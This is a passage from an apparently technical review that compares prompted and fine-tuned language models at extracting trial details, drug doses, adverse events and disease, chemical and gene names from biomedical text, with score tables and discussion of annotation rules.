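
Tuning clearly helped here. LoRA beat the step-by-step prompt by an average of 13 points on PubMed-PICO and 21 on NICTA-PIBOSO. The gains on span extraction were much smaller:

| Method | Participants | Interventions | Outcomes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two examples | 76.1 | 78.3 | 65.2 | 73.2 |
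| Step by step | 81.3 | 75.2 | 65.3 | 73.9 |
| Several lines of reasoning | 56.2 | 55.0 | 75.6 | 62.3 |
| LoRA | 79.1 | 78.7 | 73.1 | 77.0 |
| QLoRA | 79.3 | 79.3 | 74.0 | 77.5 |
| Freeze | 79.2 | 75.5 | 71.1 | 75.3 |

QLoRA, the best tuning method, scored 3.6 points higher on average than the step-by-step prompt. It gained 8.7 on outcomes but lost 2.0 on participants. Choosing the best prompt for each element would give scores of 81.3, 78.3 and 75.6, a mean of 78.4, slightly above any tuned model. This comparison favors prompting because the prompts are chosen using the test scores. Even so, it suggests the advantage of tuning on this task is small and depends on which prompt it is compared with.

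Hao and colleagues conclude that their model outperformed earlier systems, including BioLinkBERT-Large at 74.1 and AlpaPICO at 64.8. The comparison may not be like for like, because they required exact matches of whole items, whereas Ghosh and colleagues scored individual tokens. Surprisingly, an untuned 3-billion-parameter model scored 73.2 with two examples, while AlpaCare, more than twice its size, scored 47.2 with three. Better prompts, a newer base model, or differences in scoring or data preparation could explain part of that gap. Hao and colleagues add that Llama's original training data may have included these public datasets, which would inflate the scores for prompting.

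### Span scores and reviewers' judgments

Systematic reviewers need extracted answers they can use, and span scores measure usability poorly. Two errors that Hao and colleagues reported show that a usable answer can score badly and an unusable one can score well.

| Text | Model's difference from the reference | Exact matching | Relaxed matching | A reviewer listing treatments and doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
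| Trial of four drugs for a stomach infection | Adds abbreviations to two drug names and omits the general phrase "antisecretory drugs" | 2 of 5 items found | 4 of 5 items found | Has all four drugs |
| Trial of an anesthetic in 78 women | Gives "lidocaine with or without fentanyl", without either dose | Wrong | Right | Must go back for the doses |

In the first case, exact matching gives an F1 of 0.44 and relaxed matching 0.89, although the missing phrase only names the class of two of the listed drugs. In the second, relaxed matching accepts an answer that is too incomplete to use.

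The choice of reference spans can also change which model scores highest. Ghosh and colleagues trained the same systems on a second version of EBM-NLP, which uses the shorter spans with detailed labels, and merged those labels into three categories for scoring. Their tuned LLM scored 70.1 on this version, compared with 62.5 for BioLinkBERT-Large, but on the original spans it scored 64.8, compared with 74.2.

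Some researchers now score usefulness directly. *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* (2025) tests Llama 3 70B on 24 articles, judging whether an answer would be usable if the model acted as one reviewer and a person as the second. This arrangement resembles normal practice. According to *Harnessing Large-Language Models for Efficient Data Extraction in Systematic Reviews* (2025), the standard for human extraction is for two people to work independently, or at least for a second person to verify the first one's work.

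### Full trial reports and numerical results

Abstracts leave out most of the numbers needed for a meta-analysis, which statistically pools trial results. In *What level of automation is "good enough"?*, Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026) tested three LLMs from 2024 and early 2025 (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3) on 58 full trial reports about hypertension, diabetes and orthopedics. All three had high precision but poor recall. Prompts that named the outcomes of interest improved recall by up to 15%. Gemini judged whether each answer, including its own, meant the same as the reference, without being told which model had written it.

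Newer models did well in a small test by surgeons. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro eight papers on repeat knee-ligament surgery in children and asked for 48 facts from each. Two medical students had independently extracted the same facts and resolved their differences, and a surgical resident had checked the result. The resident then graded the models' answers as correct, partly correct (typically the right mean without the range) or incorrect.

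| Answers accepted, out of 384 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct only | 328 (85.4%) | 326 (84.9%) |
| Fully or partly correct | 359 (93.5%) | 363 (94.5%) |

GPT-5.2 is ahead under the strict rule and Gemini under the lenient one, so a close ranking can depend on how a reviewer treats incomplete answers. The margins are too small to rank the models. Both models were fully correct on all 32 basic facts about the studies, such as author and design, but on only 44 of 64 details of the repeat operation.

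Vivekanantha and colleagues recommend running two models and having a person verify the results. They state that at least one model was fully correct in 95% of fields, but the counts in their table add up to 339 of 384, or 88%. In 43 fields both models were wrong or both were incomplete, so a reviewer who checked only disagreements could miss some of these errors. An earlier pair, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, was also sometimes wrong when the two models agreed. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* (2026) reports accuracy of about 80% for single models and 94% where these two agreed.

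The worst results come from a test that required complete statistical findings. *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (Tan and D'Souza, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3-VL on 52 papers from five fields. Nine of the papers were medical, and these reported 328 effect sizes. Averaged over both models and all fields, F1 was 0.72 for a study's country, 0.70 for its sample size, 0.35 for its population and 0.26 for pairs of related variables. It was 0.00 for complete findings, which had to include both variables, the statistical method, any conditions and the effect size.

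The models often found the right information but combined it wrongly. On tasks that required variable pairs, 15.5% of incorrect answers swapped the predictor and the outcome. On the two most demanding tasks, 21.6% of incorrect answers matched a real pair of variables with the wrong method, number or condition. This test was stricter than most because one wrong field made the whole finding wrong. A single annotator prepared the reference answers. The papers reported associations between variables rather than randomized trials, so the scores may not carry over exactly to trial reports.

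However, trial results have the same structure. In the invented abstract, the number 1.1 is useful only if it stays linked to metformin, HbA1c and 12 weeks. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed around this requirement. An LLM interprets each study, while ordinary software does the calculations and checks every value against its source.

Unlike these tests, *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-assisted extraction with a normal review team's work, running both in parallel within working systematic reviews. In one process, people extracted the data without AI. In the other, Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus or Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the first extraction and a person verified it. Adjudicators compared the results without knowing which process had produced them. For AI-assisted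 extraction of this kind, including the human check, Vivekanantha and colleagues cite an accuracy of 91% and a median saving of 41 minutes per study. Gartlehner and colleagues caution that deciding whether two extractions agreed, and how serious an error was, required subjective judgment.

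## How well do models extract drugs, doses and adverse events?

Drug names, strengths and frequencies are easy to extract from hospital notes, even for systems older than today's LLMs. Adverse events are much harder. In a 2018 competition on discharge summaries, one system had an F1 of 98 (out of 100) for drug strengths but 28 for adverse events. In a 2026 hospital study, six small open LLMs scored between 17 and 35 on adverse events. In 2025, a tuned GPT-4o reached 87 across all entity types on patients' forum posts, but extraction from those posts is easier.

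### The fields of a medication record

The competition was part of n2c2 (National NLP Clinical Challenges), a series in which research teams build systems for the same annotated clinical texts. The 2018 organizers used 505 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a database of US intensive-care records. Four physician assistant students and three nurses marked nine types of entity that together make up a medication record. Teams could find the entities, link them to the right drugs, or do both.

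This invented note contains a dose change and a suspected reaction:

"Amlodipine increased from 5 mg to 10 mg, one tablet by mouth daily, for hypertension. Metformin 500 mg twice daily continued for type 2 diabetes. Ibuprofen 400 mg taken for 5 days for knee pain. Two weeks later both ankles swollen. No sign of heart failure. We suspect the higher dose and have gone back to 5 mg."

The table gives the record for amlodipine, the number of times each field occurs in the 303 training summaries, and the F1 of one competing system. Ju, Nguyen and colleagues describe that system in *An ensemble of neural models for nested adverse drug events* (2019). They built it from recurrent neural networks, which preceded BERT, and scored it with relaxed matching.

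| Field | In the note | Training mentions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | amlodipine | 16,223 | 95.5 |
| Strength | 5 mg, after 10 mg | 6,691 | 98.1 |
| Form | tablet | 6,651 | 95.4 |
| Frequency | daily | 6,280 | 97.3 |
| Route | by mouth | 5,475 | 95.5 |
| Dosage | one | 4,221 | 94.0 |
| Reason | hypertension | 3,855 | 62.4 |
| Adverse event | both ankles swollen | 959 | 27.9 |
| Duration | none (5 days for ibuprofen) | 592 | 81.4 |

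Strength is the amount of drug in one unit, and dosage is the number of units the patient takes. In everyday speech, "dose" covers both.

The best team in the competition had an overall F1 of 94.2 for finding entities. For linking them, the top score was 96.3 when the organizers supplied the correct entities and 89.1 when systems had to find the entities first. Adverse events have little effect on these overall scores because they make up only 1.9% of the entities in the training notes. A system that missed all of them would lose about two points of recall. Ju and colleagues' system had an overall F1 of 92.6, but it found only one in five adverse events, and fewer than half of the ones it reported were correct.

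Definitions of an adverse drug event also differ between datasets. The n2c2 organizers used the World Health Organization's definition, an injury from medical care involving a drug, which includes harm from an overdose. *Intelligent Framework for Adverse Drug Event Identification Using Large Language Models* limits the term to harm at standard doses, so a model that extracts an overdose injury would be correct only under the n2c2 definition.

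### Why doses are easier than adverse events

Rarity does not fully explain the low score for adverse events, because durations are even rarer and scored 81.4. The form of the text also matters. A strength is nearly always a number and a unit close to a drug name, and even models from 2024 handled such cases well. Four of the seven models in MedS-Bench returned the right dose for 22 of 23 sentences.

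Dose changes are harder. In the invented note, "5 mg", "10 mg" and the second "5 mg" are all correct entities, so a system that marks all three gets full credit. But the patient's medication list needs only the current strength, and an NER score does not measure whether a system can find it by interpreting "increased from" and "gone back to".

The adverse event requires more interpretation at every step. Doctors can describe swollen ankles in many ways, and "both ankles swollen" could also describe a symptom of heart failure or the reason for prescribing a diuretic. Once a system has decided that the swelling is a suspected reaction, it still has to choose between three drugs. The doctor wrote "the higher dose" without naming a drug, so the system has to recognize that only amlodipine's dose had risen. General medical knowledge is not enough to identify the drug, because ibuprofen can cause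 swelling too.

One phrase can also have two roles. If the doctor had prescribed something for the swelling, the swelling would be both an adverse event of amlodipine and the reason for the new drug. Ju and colleagues counted 60 spans with more than one type in the training summaries. A standard tagger gives each token one tag, so it cannot record both types.

Adverse events are also harder to link to a drug when they appear far from its name. Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a natural language processing system using transformer-based models*, tuned encoder models on the n2c2 summaries to decide whether each drug mention had an associated adverse event. They found that 15 words on either side of the drug name covered about 80% of the events. In the invented note, "swollen" is the 40th word after "Amlodipine" and the 15th after "Ibuprofen". A 15-word window would therefore leave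 out the swelling for amlodipine, the correct drug, and include it for ibuprofen.

Longer windows lowered performance. The team's main measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high only if a model stays precise as it finds more of the true cases. BERT scored 67.0 with 15 words on each side and 30.6 with 100, probably because the extra text mentioned other drugs and illnesses.

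Accuracy would have hidden these differences because only 606 of the 10,575 drug mentions in the test notes had an adverse event. A program that always answered "no" would be right 94.3% of the time, while the best tuned encoders were right 96.5% of the time.

Wu, Ruan and colleagues got their highest score, 84.0, by splitting each summary into quarters and using Clinical-Longformer, an encoder that accepts up to 4,096 tokens. They conclude that splitting notes generally works better than using windows. However, the split method detects whether a passage contains an adverse event, while the window method detects whether a particular drug has one. Random guessing would also score higher with the split method, because on this measure it scores about the proportion of true cases. That proportion is at least 19% for quarters, since 76.7% of the test notes contain at least one event, and 5.7%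 for drug mentions.

The same team also tuned models on Vanderbilt University Medical Center's own notes about children taking either of two antidepressants, where the best score was 53.6. Annotators had to make fine distinctions in these notes. Adverse events included plans to change the dose if a side effect got worse, but not dose changes made because the drug wasn't working.

### Medical orders in conversations

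Prompted LLMs show a similar pattern when they extract a doctor's orders from speech. *Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used transcripts of consultations, many of them simulated. The test set had 100 conversations with 255 orders for medicines, laboratory tests, scans and follow-up visits. For each order, a system had to give its type, a description (including any dose), the reason, and the line numbers where the doctor gave it.

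For this task, a model must find drugs and their doses and also decide which ones to include. In one example, the doctor says to continue omeprazole at 20 milligrams a day, but the reference answer leaves it out because the patient already had the prescription.

The scores below are F1 for each field. For descriptions and reasons, F1 measures how many words the answer shares with the reference.

| Model and prompt | Type | Description | Source lines | Reason | Mean |
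|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, detailed instructions | 81.5 | 66.8 | 63.0 | 29.5 | 60.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, detailed instructions | 74.7 | 64.1 | 60.4 | 41.3 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3 32B, two examples | 71.6 | 58.0 | 48.4 | 35.6 | 53.4 |
| MedGemma 27B (medical), one example | 66.2 | 54.5 | 52.5 | 30.5 | 50.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout, one example | 50.9 | 39.1 | 41.3 | 19.8 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt, one example | 59.3 | 39.5 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 30.1 |
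| Llama 3.2 3B, one example | 29.6 | 19.6 | 5.6 | 9.0 | 15.9 |

The five best systems all scored lowest on the reason for the order, which was also the second-weakest field in n2c2. This is partly because the reference annotations give no reason for about a fifth of the orders. The prompt also mattered a great deal. GPT-4 with detailed instructions and an enforced output format scored twice as high as GPT-4o with a simple prompt. Part of that gap comes from GPT-4o's near-zero score for source lines, but GPT-4 still averaged 59 on the other three fields, compared with 40 for GPT-4o.

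The Llama 4 result comes from Karim and Uzuner's *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-OE 2025* (2025). They used the general-purpose model without tuning. Its mean score was 32.5 with no examples and 37.8 with one, while an older Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 28.0. Their team ranked fifth of the six that Corbeil and colleagues list, but Karim and Uzuner report 17 teams.

In their error analysis, the model usually found the right order but lost its timing and numbers. For a white blood cell test due in two to three weeks, it returned "blood work". In another case, it replaced the reason for an order, a count of 23,000, with "to review lab results". It also mistook "two to three weeks" for the timing of a follow-up visit and invented an email follow-up that the doctor had not ordered. In the test set, 13.3% of its orders had no reason.

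A missing time or number is a serious error in a medication record. If a system recorded "amlodipine 10 mg daily" as "blood pressure medicine", the entry would be broadly correct but useless for prescribing.

### Tuning and worked examples on forum posts

*Supervised Fine-Tuning or In-Context Learning?* (Baroian, 2025) compared task-specific tuning with few-shot prompting on CADEC, a corpus of 1,250 posts from the patient forum AskAPatient. Each post reviews either the cholesterol drug Lipitor or the painkiller diclofenac, so there is little doubt about which drug to blame for a reaction. Models still have to separate adverse drug reactions from the diseases and symptoms that led patients to take the drug. A fifth type, "finding", is used alongside drugs, reactions, diseases and symptoms for unclear cases and problems that the patient did not personally experience.

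Baroian tuned three encoder models on 64% of the posts and kept 20% for testing. He gave GPT-4o either a long prompt, with annotation rules and five full posts, or a short one with three one-line examples. He also tuned GPT-4o with the long prompt, but a $20 budget limited him to 100 training posts.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, tuned | 55.3 | 66.7 | 60.5 |
| BioClinicalBERT (medical), tuned | 56.3 | 68.6 | 61.8 |
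| RoBERTa-large, tuned | 59.8 | 69.9 | 64.5 |
| GPT-4o, long prompt | 72.9 | 85.4 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 83.5 | 82.6 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o, tuned, long prompt | 85.3 | 88.9 | 87.1 |

The tuned model scored 8.5 points higher than the untuned model with the same prompt, but only 4 points higher than the untuned model with the short prompt. Baroian did not tune with the short prompt, so the best combination of tuning and prompt may score above 87.1.

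The short prompt did well even though its examples contradict CADEC's definitions. It labels "mild headache" in "mild headache from Lipitor" as a symptom, but CADEC defines it as an adverse drug reaction. The model may have used the examples mainly to learn the output format.

The encoder scores are probably too low. Baroian notes that other researchers got about 66 on CADEC with similar encoders under exact matching, and he recommends repeating the experiment. He trained all three encoders with the same settings, which he did not try to optimize. He also does not specify whether he scored single tags or whole entities, and tag-by-tag scoring would give GPT-4o credit for partly marked reactions. Even so, the tuned GPT-4o scores well above 78.8, the best earlier result he cites for all five types.

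An F1 of 87 on CADEC cannot be compared with 28 on the n2c2 summaries, because adverse drug reactions make up 69% of CADEC's entities and under 2% of n2c2's. Only 6% of CADEC's entities are diseases or symptoms, so a model could mislabel most of those as reactions with little effect on its overall score.

Distillation, which means training a small model on a larger model's output, avoids the expense of hand-labelling examples. In 2023, Gu, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft had GPT-3.5 label adverse drug events in biomedical text and then trained PubMedBERT, a small encoder, on those labels. On a standard set of sentences from case reports, PubMedBERT's F1 was more than 6 points higher than GPT-3.5's and more than 5 points higher than GPT-4's. A small model can outperform the model that labelled its training data if the labelling mistakes are inconsistent, because training on many examples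 averages them out. It would still learn any mistake that the larger model made every time. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and sentences from case reports are much simpler than hospital notes.

### Hospital notes and safety reports in 2026

The least favorable recent result comes from *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026), in which researchers at Lausanne University Hospital tested six open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters. They chose small models because many hospitals cannot send patient data to outside companies and lack the hardware to run large models. Each model received instructions in French and no examples.

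In one task, models searched 400 discharge letters from the cancer department for 12 types of immune-related adverse events, including colitis, hepatitis and diabetes. These harms occur when immunotherapy, which helps the immune system attack a tumor, also makes it attack healthy organs. All of these conditions can have other causes, so a model that finds "diabetes" in a letter still has to work out whether the treatment caused it.

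The researchers also tested simple retrieval. They inserted two invented sentences about a dinosaur called Jackson and his color at separate points in hospital letters, then asked what color he was.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Dinosaur question, F1 | Adverse events, mean F1 over 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi4 | 14 | 92.8 | 35 |
| Mistral-small | 24 | 99.7 | 29 |
| Meditron3-Phi4 (medical) | 14 | 76.1 | 26 |
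| Falcon3 | 10 | 97.7 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 99.8 | 21 |
| Meditron3 (medical) | 8 | 88.7 | 17 |

Llama 3.1 answered the dinosaur question almost perfectly but came fifth on adverse events, so its ability to find a sentence in a long letter was not what limited it. Scores also varied by type of event. Phi4 scored 67 on pancreatitis, 55 on diabetes and 54 on colitis, but no model scored above 11 on neurological events or 9 on rheumatological ones. One reason may be that joint pain and weakness have many possible causes in people with cancer. The order of the models is uncertain because the 95% intervals for Phi4 (25 to 42) and Mistral-small (20 to 35) overlap.

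The researchers judged the models inadequate for extracting adverse events. The low scores support that judgment for small models without examples or tuning, but they are weaker evidence about LLMs in general, because all six models date from 2024 or early 2025 and the study included no model tuned for adverse events. On a different task in the same study, finding names, dates and other identifying details, an encoder tuned on 3,010 of the hospital's own documents scored 94, while the best LLMs scored 34.

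Some errors in such tests may come from unfamiliar annotation rules. Dalmia (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Post-Discharge Clinical Action Extraction*, compared prompted LLMs with tuned BERT models at finding follow-up tasks in discharge notes. She argues that when annotators do not record why they marked a passage, researchers cannot tell whether a model misunderstood the medicine or only the labelling convention. In the invented note, a model might leave out the ankle swelling because the doctor only "suspected" a reaction. That choice would be defensible, but the reference might count it as an error.

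Published results for GPT-4 on adverse events vary too much for any single figure to be a good guide. Wu, Ruan and colleagues cite earlier work on the n2c2 summaries in which GPT-4 had an F1 of 25 and a tuned model that marks spans had 52. Tuned generative models in the same comparison averaged 15, with a standard deviation of 22 between runs. The 2026 systematic review *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* cites a study in which GPT-4, given a prompt with instructions based on its earlier errors, scored 92.1 on adverse drug reactions, ahead of tuned Llama and DeepSeek models. Differences in text, prompt and matching rule could all have contributed to these conflicting results.

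Safety reports, which doctors, patients and drug companies file when they suspect a reaction, are a more promising source because the reporter has usually named a drug and a harm. The same review describes systems that combined tuned LLMs with other neural networks and found entities more accurately in US vaccine safety reports and social media posts. *Does generative AI mean the "end of history" for pharmacovigilance automation?* recommends restricting models to standard medical terms and checking their output against a fixed schema, so that staff can review discrepancies systematically. For the amlodipine note, such checks could reject a misspelled drug or a missing strength, but they would not detect a record that attributed the reaction to ibuprofen.

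## How well do models recognise diseases, chemicals and genes in biomedical text?

Models recognise names more accurately in abstracts of published papers than in discharge summaries, which are less tidy. Tuned models reach an F1 score of about 93 out of 100 for chemicals, 88 for diseases and 84 for genes when they are trained and tested on the same collection. Models that are only prompted do worse, by an amount that depends on the type of entity. In 2025, GPT-5 with five worked examples scored 8 points below the best tuned model on chemicals and 22 points below it on diseases. This gap seems to come much more from each collection's annotation rules, which set which names count and where a name starts and ends, than from missing medical knowledge.

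### What the corpora label

Four corpora supply most of the published scores. A fifth, RareDis, covers rare diseases.

| Corpus | Text | What the annotators marked | Entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR | Abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers | Chemicals and diseases | 28,800 |
| NCBI Disease | PubMed abstracts | Diseases | 6,300 |
| BC2GM | Single sentences from abstracts | Genes and gene products, as one type | 24,453 |
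| GENIA | Molecular biology abstracts | Proteins, DNA, RNA, cell types and cell lines | 50,509 |
| RareDis | 1,041 reference articles on rare disorders | Rare diseases, other diseases, signs and symptoms | 13,298 |

The counts for BC5CDR and NCBI Disease come from *Retrieval augmented generation based dynamic prompting for few-shot biomedical named entity recognition* (2025), and the count for BC2GM comes from *Enhancing Biomedical Named Entity Recognition via Multiple Programming Languages Instruction Tuning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

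The corpora categorise the same material differently. BC2GM puts genes and their products in one category, while GENIA separates proteins from DNA. GENIA also allows one entity inside another. *A Unified Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Framework with Large Language Models* (Lv, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "IL-5 promoter/enhancer-luciferase gene construct", which counts as DNA and contains two proteins, "IL-5" and "luciferase". BC5CDR and NCBI Disease have no nested entities, but they define disease differently, since "pain" counts in BC5CDR but not in NCBI Disease.

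RareDis makes the finest distinctions. A disease is rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the US or fewer than 1 in 2,000 in the European Union. A sign is something another person can observe or measure, whereas only the patient feels a symptom. These definitions do not settle every case. One article describes children with an enzyme deficiency who may have vomiting, refusal to eat, progressive lethargy and coma, but the reference annotation lists only refusal to eat and lethargy as symptoms.

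Such differences make it risky to merge corpora for training. Li, Zhang and colleagues point out that a mention labelled in one corpus can have a different label, or none, in another.

### Prompted and tuned models on the same tests

The most widely reused comparison is Chen, Hu and colleagues' *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* (*Nature Communications*, 2025). They tested four LLMs on 12 datasets, two of them for NER. The scores below are F1 with exact matching.

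| Model | Set-up | Chemicals (BC5CDR) | Diseases (NCBI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | No examples | 39.4 | 22.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | Five examples | 55.3 | 48.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | Five examples | 72.3 | 43.1 |
| GPT-4 | No examples | 79.9 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4 | One example | 83.3 | 59.9 |
| GPT-4 | Five examples | 79.8 | 63.9 |
| PMC LLaMA 13B (medical) | Tuned | 90.6 | 83.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | Tuned | 91.5 | 86.8 |
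| PubMedBERT (medical encoder) | Tuned | 95.0 | 90.9 |

When prompted without examples, Llama 2 scored lower than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at recognising both chemicals and diseases. After tuning, it beat GPT-4's best prompted scores by 8 points on chemicals and 23 on diseases. Adding examples to the prompt helped GPT-4 on diseases but not reliably on chemicals, where one example worked better than five.

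Chen, Hu and colleagues took the PubMedBERT scores from earlier publications. Others have tuned the same encoder and got lower scores. Li, Zhang and colleagues list 93.2 for chemicals and 86.9 for diseases, and *GLiNER-BioMed* reports 85.6 for diseases. The true lead of encoders over tuned LLMs is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests, and there may be no lead on diseases.

Results for a newer model point the same way. Chen, Su and Sun (2025), in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Biomedical Named Entity Recognition*, tuned Qwen3, a general-purpose family of open models. Their method, BioSelectTune, trains on only the harder half of the sentences that contain entities. To find them, a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, gives each training example a difficulty score:

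difficulty = PPL(answer | input) ÷ PPL(answer)

PPL stands for perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. A ratio close to 1 means that reading the input (the instruction plus the sentence) hardly helped the small model predict the correct list of entities. The method discards examples with a ratio of 1 or more and keeps the highest-scoring half.

The first version of this filter threw out every sentence without an entity, because an empty list is easy to predict. Chen, Su and Sun put them all back because such sentences teach a model not to invent entities.

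| Model | Diseases (NCBI) | Chemicals (BC5CDR) | Diseases (BC5CDR) | Genes (BC2GM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 67.4 | 83.7 | 67.8 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned on all examples | 86.8 | 91.6 | 86.1 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, BioSelectTune | 88.3 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 81.4 |
| BioMedBERT (medical encoder), tuned | 87.8 | 93.3 | 85.6 | 84.5 |

Tuning accounts for nearly all of the gain over GPT-4. Choosing the examples added between 0.4 and 1.5 points on three tests and lowered the score by 0.4 on the fourth. Even these small gains may be overstated, because Chen, Su and Sun compared several proportions of the data and reported the best scores in their main results. Their model beats BioMedBERT (a later name for PubMedBERT) by 0.5 and 0.1 points on diseases but trails it by 1.4 on chemicals and 3.1 on genes, so their conclusion that it outperforms BioMedBERT holds only for diseases. A smaller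 version, Qwen3-4B, scored only slightly lower, with 85.0 on NCBI Disease and 92.1 on chemicals.

BioSelectTune scored 83.1 on NLM-Gene, slightly above its BC2GM score, but only 73.7 on NLM-Chem, which consists of full articles. It had not trained on either corpus. Its recall on NLM-Chem was 65.0, so it missed about a third of the chemicals. BioMedBERT scored slightly higher on NLM-Chem, at 74.2.

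Tuned models have improved slowly since then. Li, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) tuned Llama 3.1 8B separately on each corpus to write its entities as Python, C++ and Java code, and kept an entity if at least two of the three versions contained it. The F1 was 88.3 for NCBI diseases, 93.3 for chemicals and 84.6 for genes. Removing any one programming language lowered the average by less than half a point. AIONER, an encoder trained on several corpora, scored 89.6 for diseases. Epron, Coulet and Alam (2026), in *Analysing Lightweight Large Language Models for Biomedical Named Entity Recognition*, found no improvement from tuning on many output formats, though some single formats consistently did better than others.

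A tuned LLM can score slightly higher with more training data. Lv and colleagues reached 94.3 on BC5CDR chemicals, but they list 9,141 training sentences for that task, twice as many as Li, Zhang and colleagues used.

### Rare diseases, signs and symptoms

Tuning made a larger difference on RareDis, whose categories are harder to guess. Xi, Deng and Wang (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Rare Disease Named Entity Recognition*, used a separate prompt for each type of entity. They gave GPT-4o either instructions alone or instructions with up to 16 examples, and tuned the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 729 documents. They tested both models on 208 other documents. The table gives exact-match F1 scores.

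| Entity type | Mentions in test set | GPT-4o, zero-shot | GPT-4o, few-shot | GPT-4o-mini, tuned | BioClinicalBERT, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disease | 1,088 | 70.2 | 77.6 | 83.7 | 70.4 |
| Other disease | 471 | 31.4 | 51.8 | 70.2 | 49.1 |
| Sign | 1,061 | 39.2 | 47.8 | 54.1 | 53.8 |
| Symptom | 53 | 23.0 | 22.3 | 61.4 | 64.8 |

The tuned GPT-4o-mini beat the larger prompted model on every entity type. Its F1 of 83.7 for rare diseases is about the same as the average agreement between human annotators, an F1 of 83.5 over all types.

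The comparison with the encoder, BioClinicalBERT, is less reliable. Xi and colleagues took its scores from an earlier study, and their paper gives two different figures for rare diseases, 70.4 in one table and 83.7 in another. The 83.7 looks like a copying error, because it is listed with exactly the same precision and recall as the tuned GPT-4o-mini, and they mostly use 70.4 in the text. If 83.7 were right, the tuned LLM would have no lead on rare diseases. The two models are close on signs and symptoms, where the test set has only 53 symptoms, so a single mention changes recall by almost 2 points.

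The prompted scores are the best of several set-ups, which favors prompting. The best few-shot method searched the whole training set for the examples most similar to each test passage, so a hospital using it would need much the same annotated documents as for tuning. Randomly chosen examples did consistently worse.

Adding definitions and a list of common mistakes to the instructions raised GPT-4o's recall on rare diseases from 46.3 to 57.6 with little loss of precision, but lowered its F1 on signs from 39.2 to 27.8.

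### Why a model that knows a disease can mark the wrong words

Any recent LLM can explain the disease in this invented sentence: "Two brothers with severe early-onset Duchenne muscular dystrophy reported leg pain." To get credit under exact matching, it must also choose between "muscular dystrophy", "Duchenne muscular dystrophy" and two longer versions that begin with "early-onset" or "severe", and decide whether leg pain is a disease.

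Exact matching counts each near miss as both a wrong item and a missed one, so a model can find every disease in a text and still score badly.

Lv and colleagues classified the errors of a tuned model, GLM4-9B, on CMeEE-V2, a Chinese medical corpus with nine entity types and nested entities. Of the 641 wrong answers, 252 overlapped a real entity and had the right type but the wrong boundaries, and 166 overlapped one but had both the wrong boundaries and the wrong type. The paper counts both groups as boundary errors, 65.2% of the total, although only 39% of all wrong answers had a boundary problem alone. About half of the boundary errors were within two tokens of the correct length. Another 84 wrong answers had the right words but the wrong type, and 139 matched nothing in the reference. These counts exclude entities that the model missed altogether.

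To reduce these errors, they trained a second model to accept or reject each entity. Its training examples included correct entities and copies with their boundaries shifted by one or two tokens. This removed 13% of the boundary-only errors and raised F1 from 76.2 to 77.3. The gain is small for a method aimed directly at the main problem, perhaps because the correct boundary is often a matter of convention. For example, the paper's illustration of three output formats marks the same stretch of DNA as "peri-kappa B site" in two of them and as "peri-kappa B" in the other.

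Prompted models make similar mistakes. Xi and colleagues analysed GPT-4o's few-shot answers and found that for rare diseases, 51% were correct, 20% had the wrong boundaries, 15% were spurious and 14% were missed entities. For signs, only 23% were correct, 31% had the wrong boundaries and 33% were spurious. These shares are only a rough guide, because the rare-disease shares imply an F1 of about 60, well below the 77.6 in the main results, so the two analyses must have counted differently.

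For symptoms, 46% of GPT-4o's answers were spurious, and many of these were words such as "fatigue" and "nausea" that the annotators had not labelled as symptoms. The prompt had defined symptoms as what a patient feels, "such as pain, fatigue, or nausea", so GPT-4o was following instructions that did not match the annotators' practice.

Xi and colleagues added definitions from Orphanet, a database of rare diseases, to some prompts, but F1 improved in only 3 of 16 comparisons, by an average of 1.3 points in those three.

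A model tuned on other corpora has the same difficulty. Lv and colleagues tuned one model on four corpora, including an English one that labels diseases, and then tested it on NCBI Disease, which it had not seen. It scored 69.2, compared with 52.7 for GPT-4 and 63.0 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Models tuned on NCBI Disease itself score about 88. Some of that 19-point gap may reflect extra training on disease names in general, but the corpus's own labelling habits probably explain much of it.

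*Beyond Agreement* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight LLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on the same documents. All eight agreed on 1,496 entities, but 90 of those (6.0%) were wrong by the corpus's rules. The causes included differences in entity boundaries, entity types and conventions about what to annotate. Eight models are unlikely to have made up the same entity by chance, so many of these answers were probably reasonable readings of the text.

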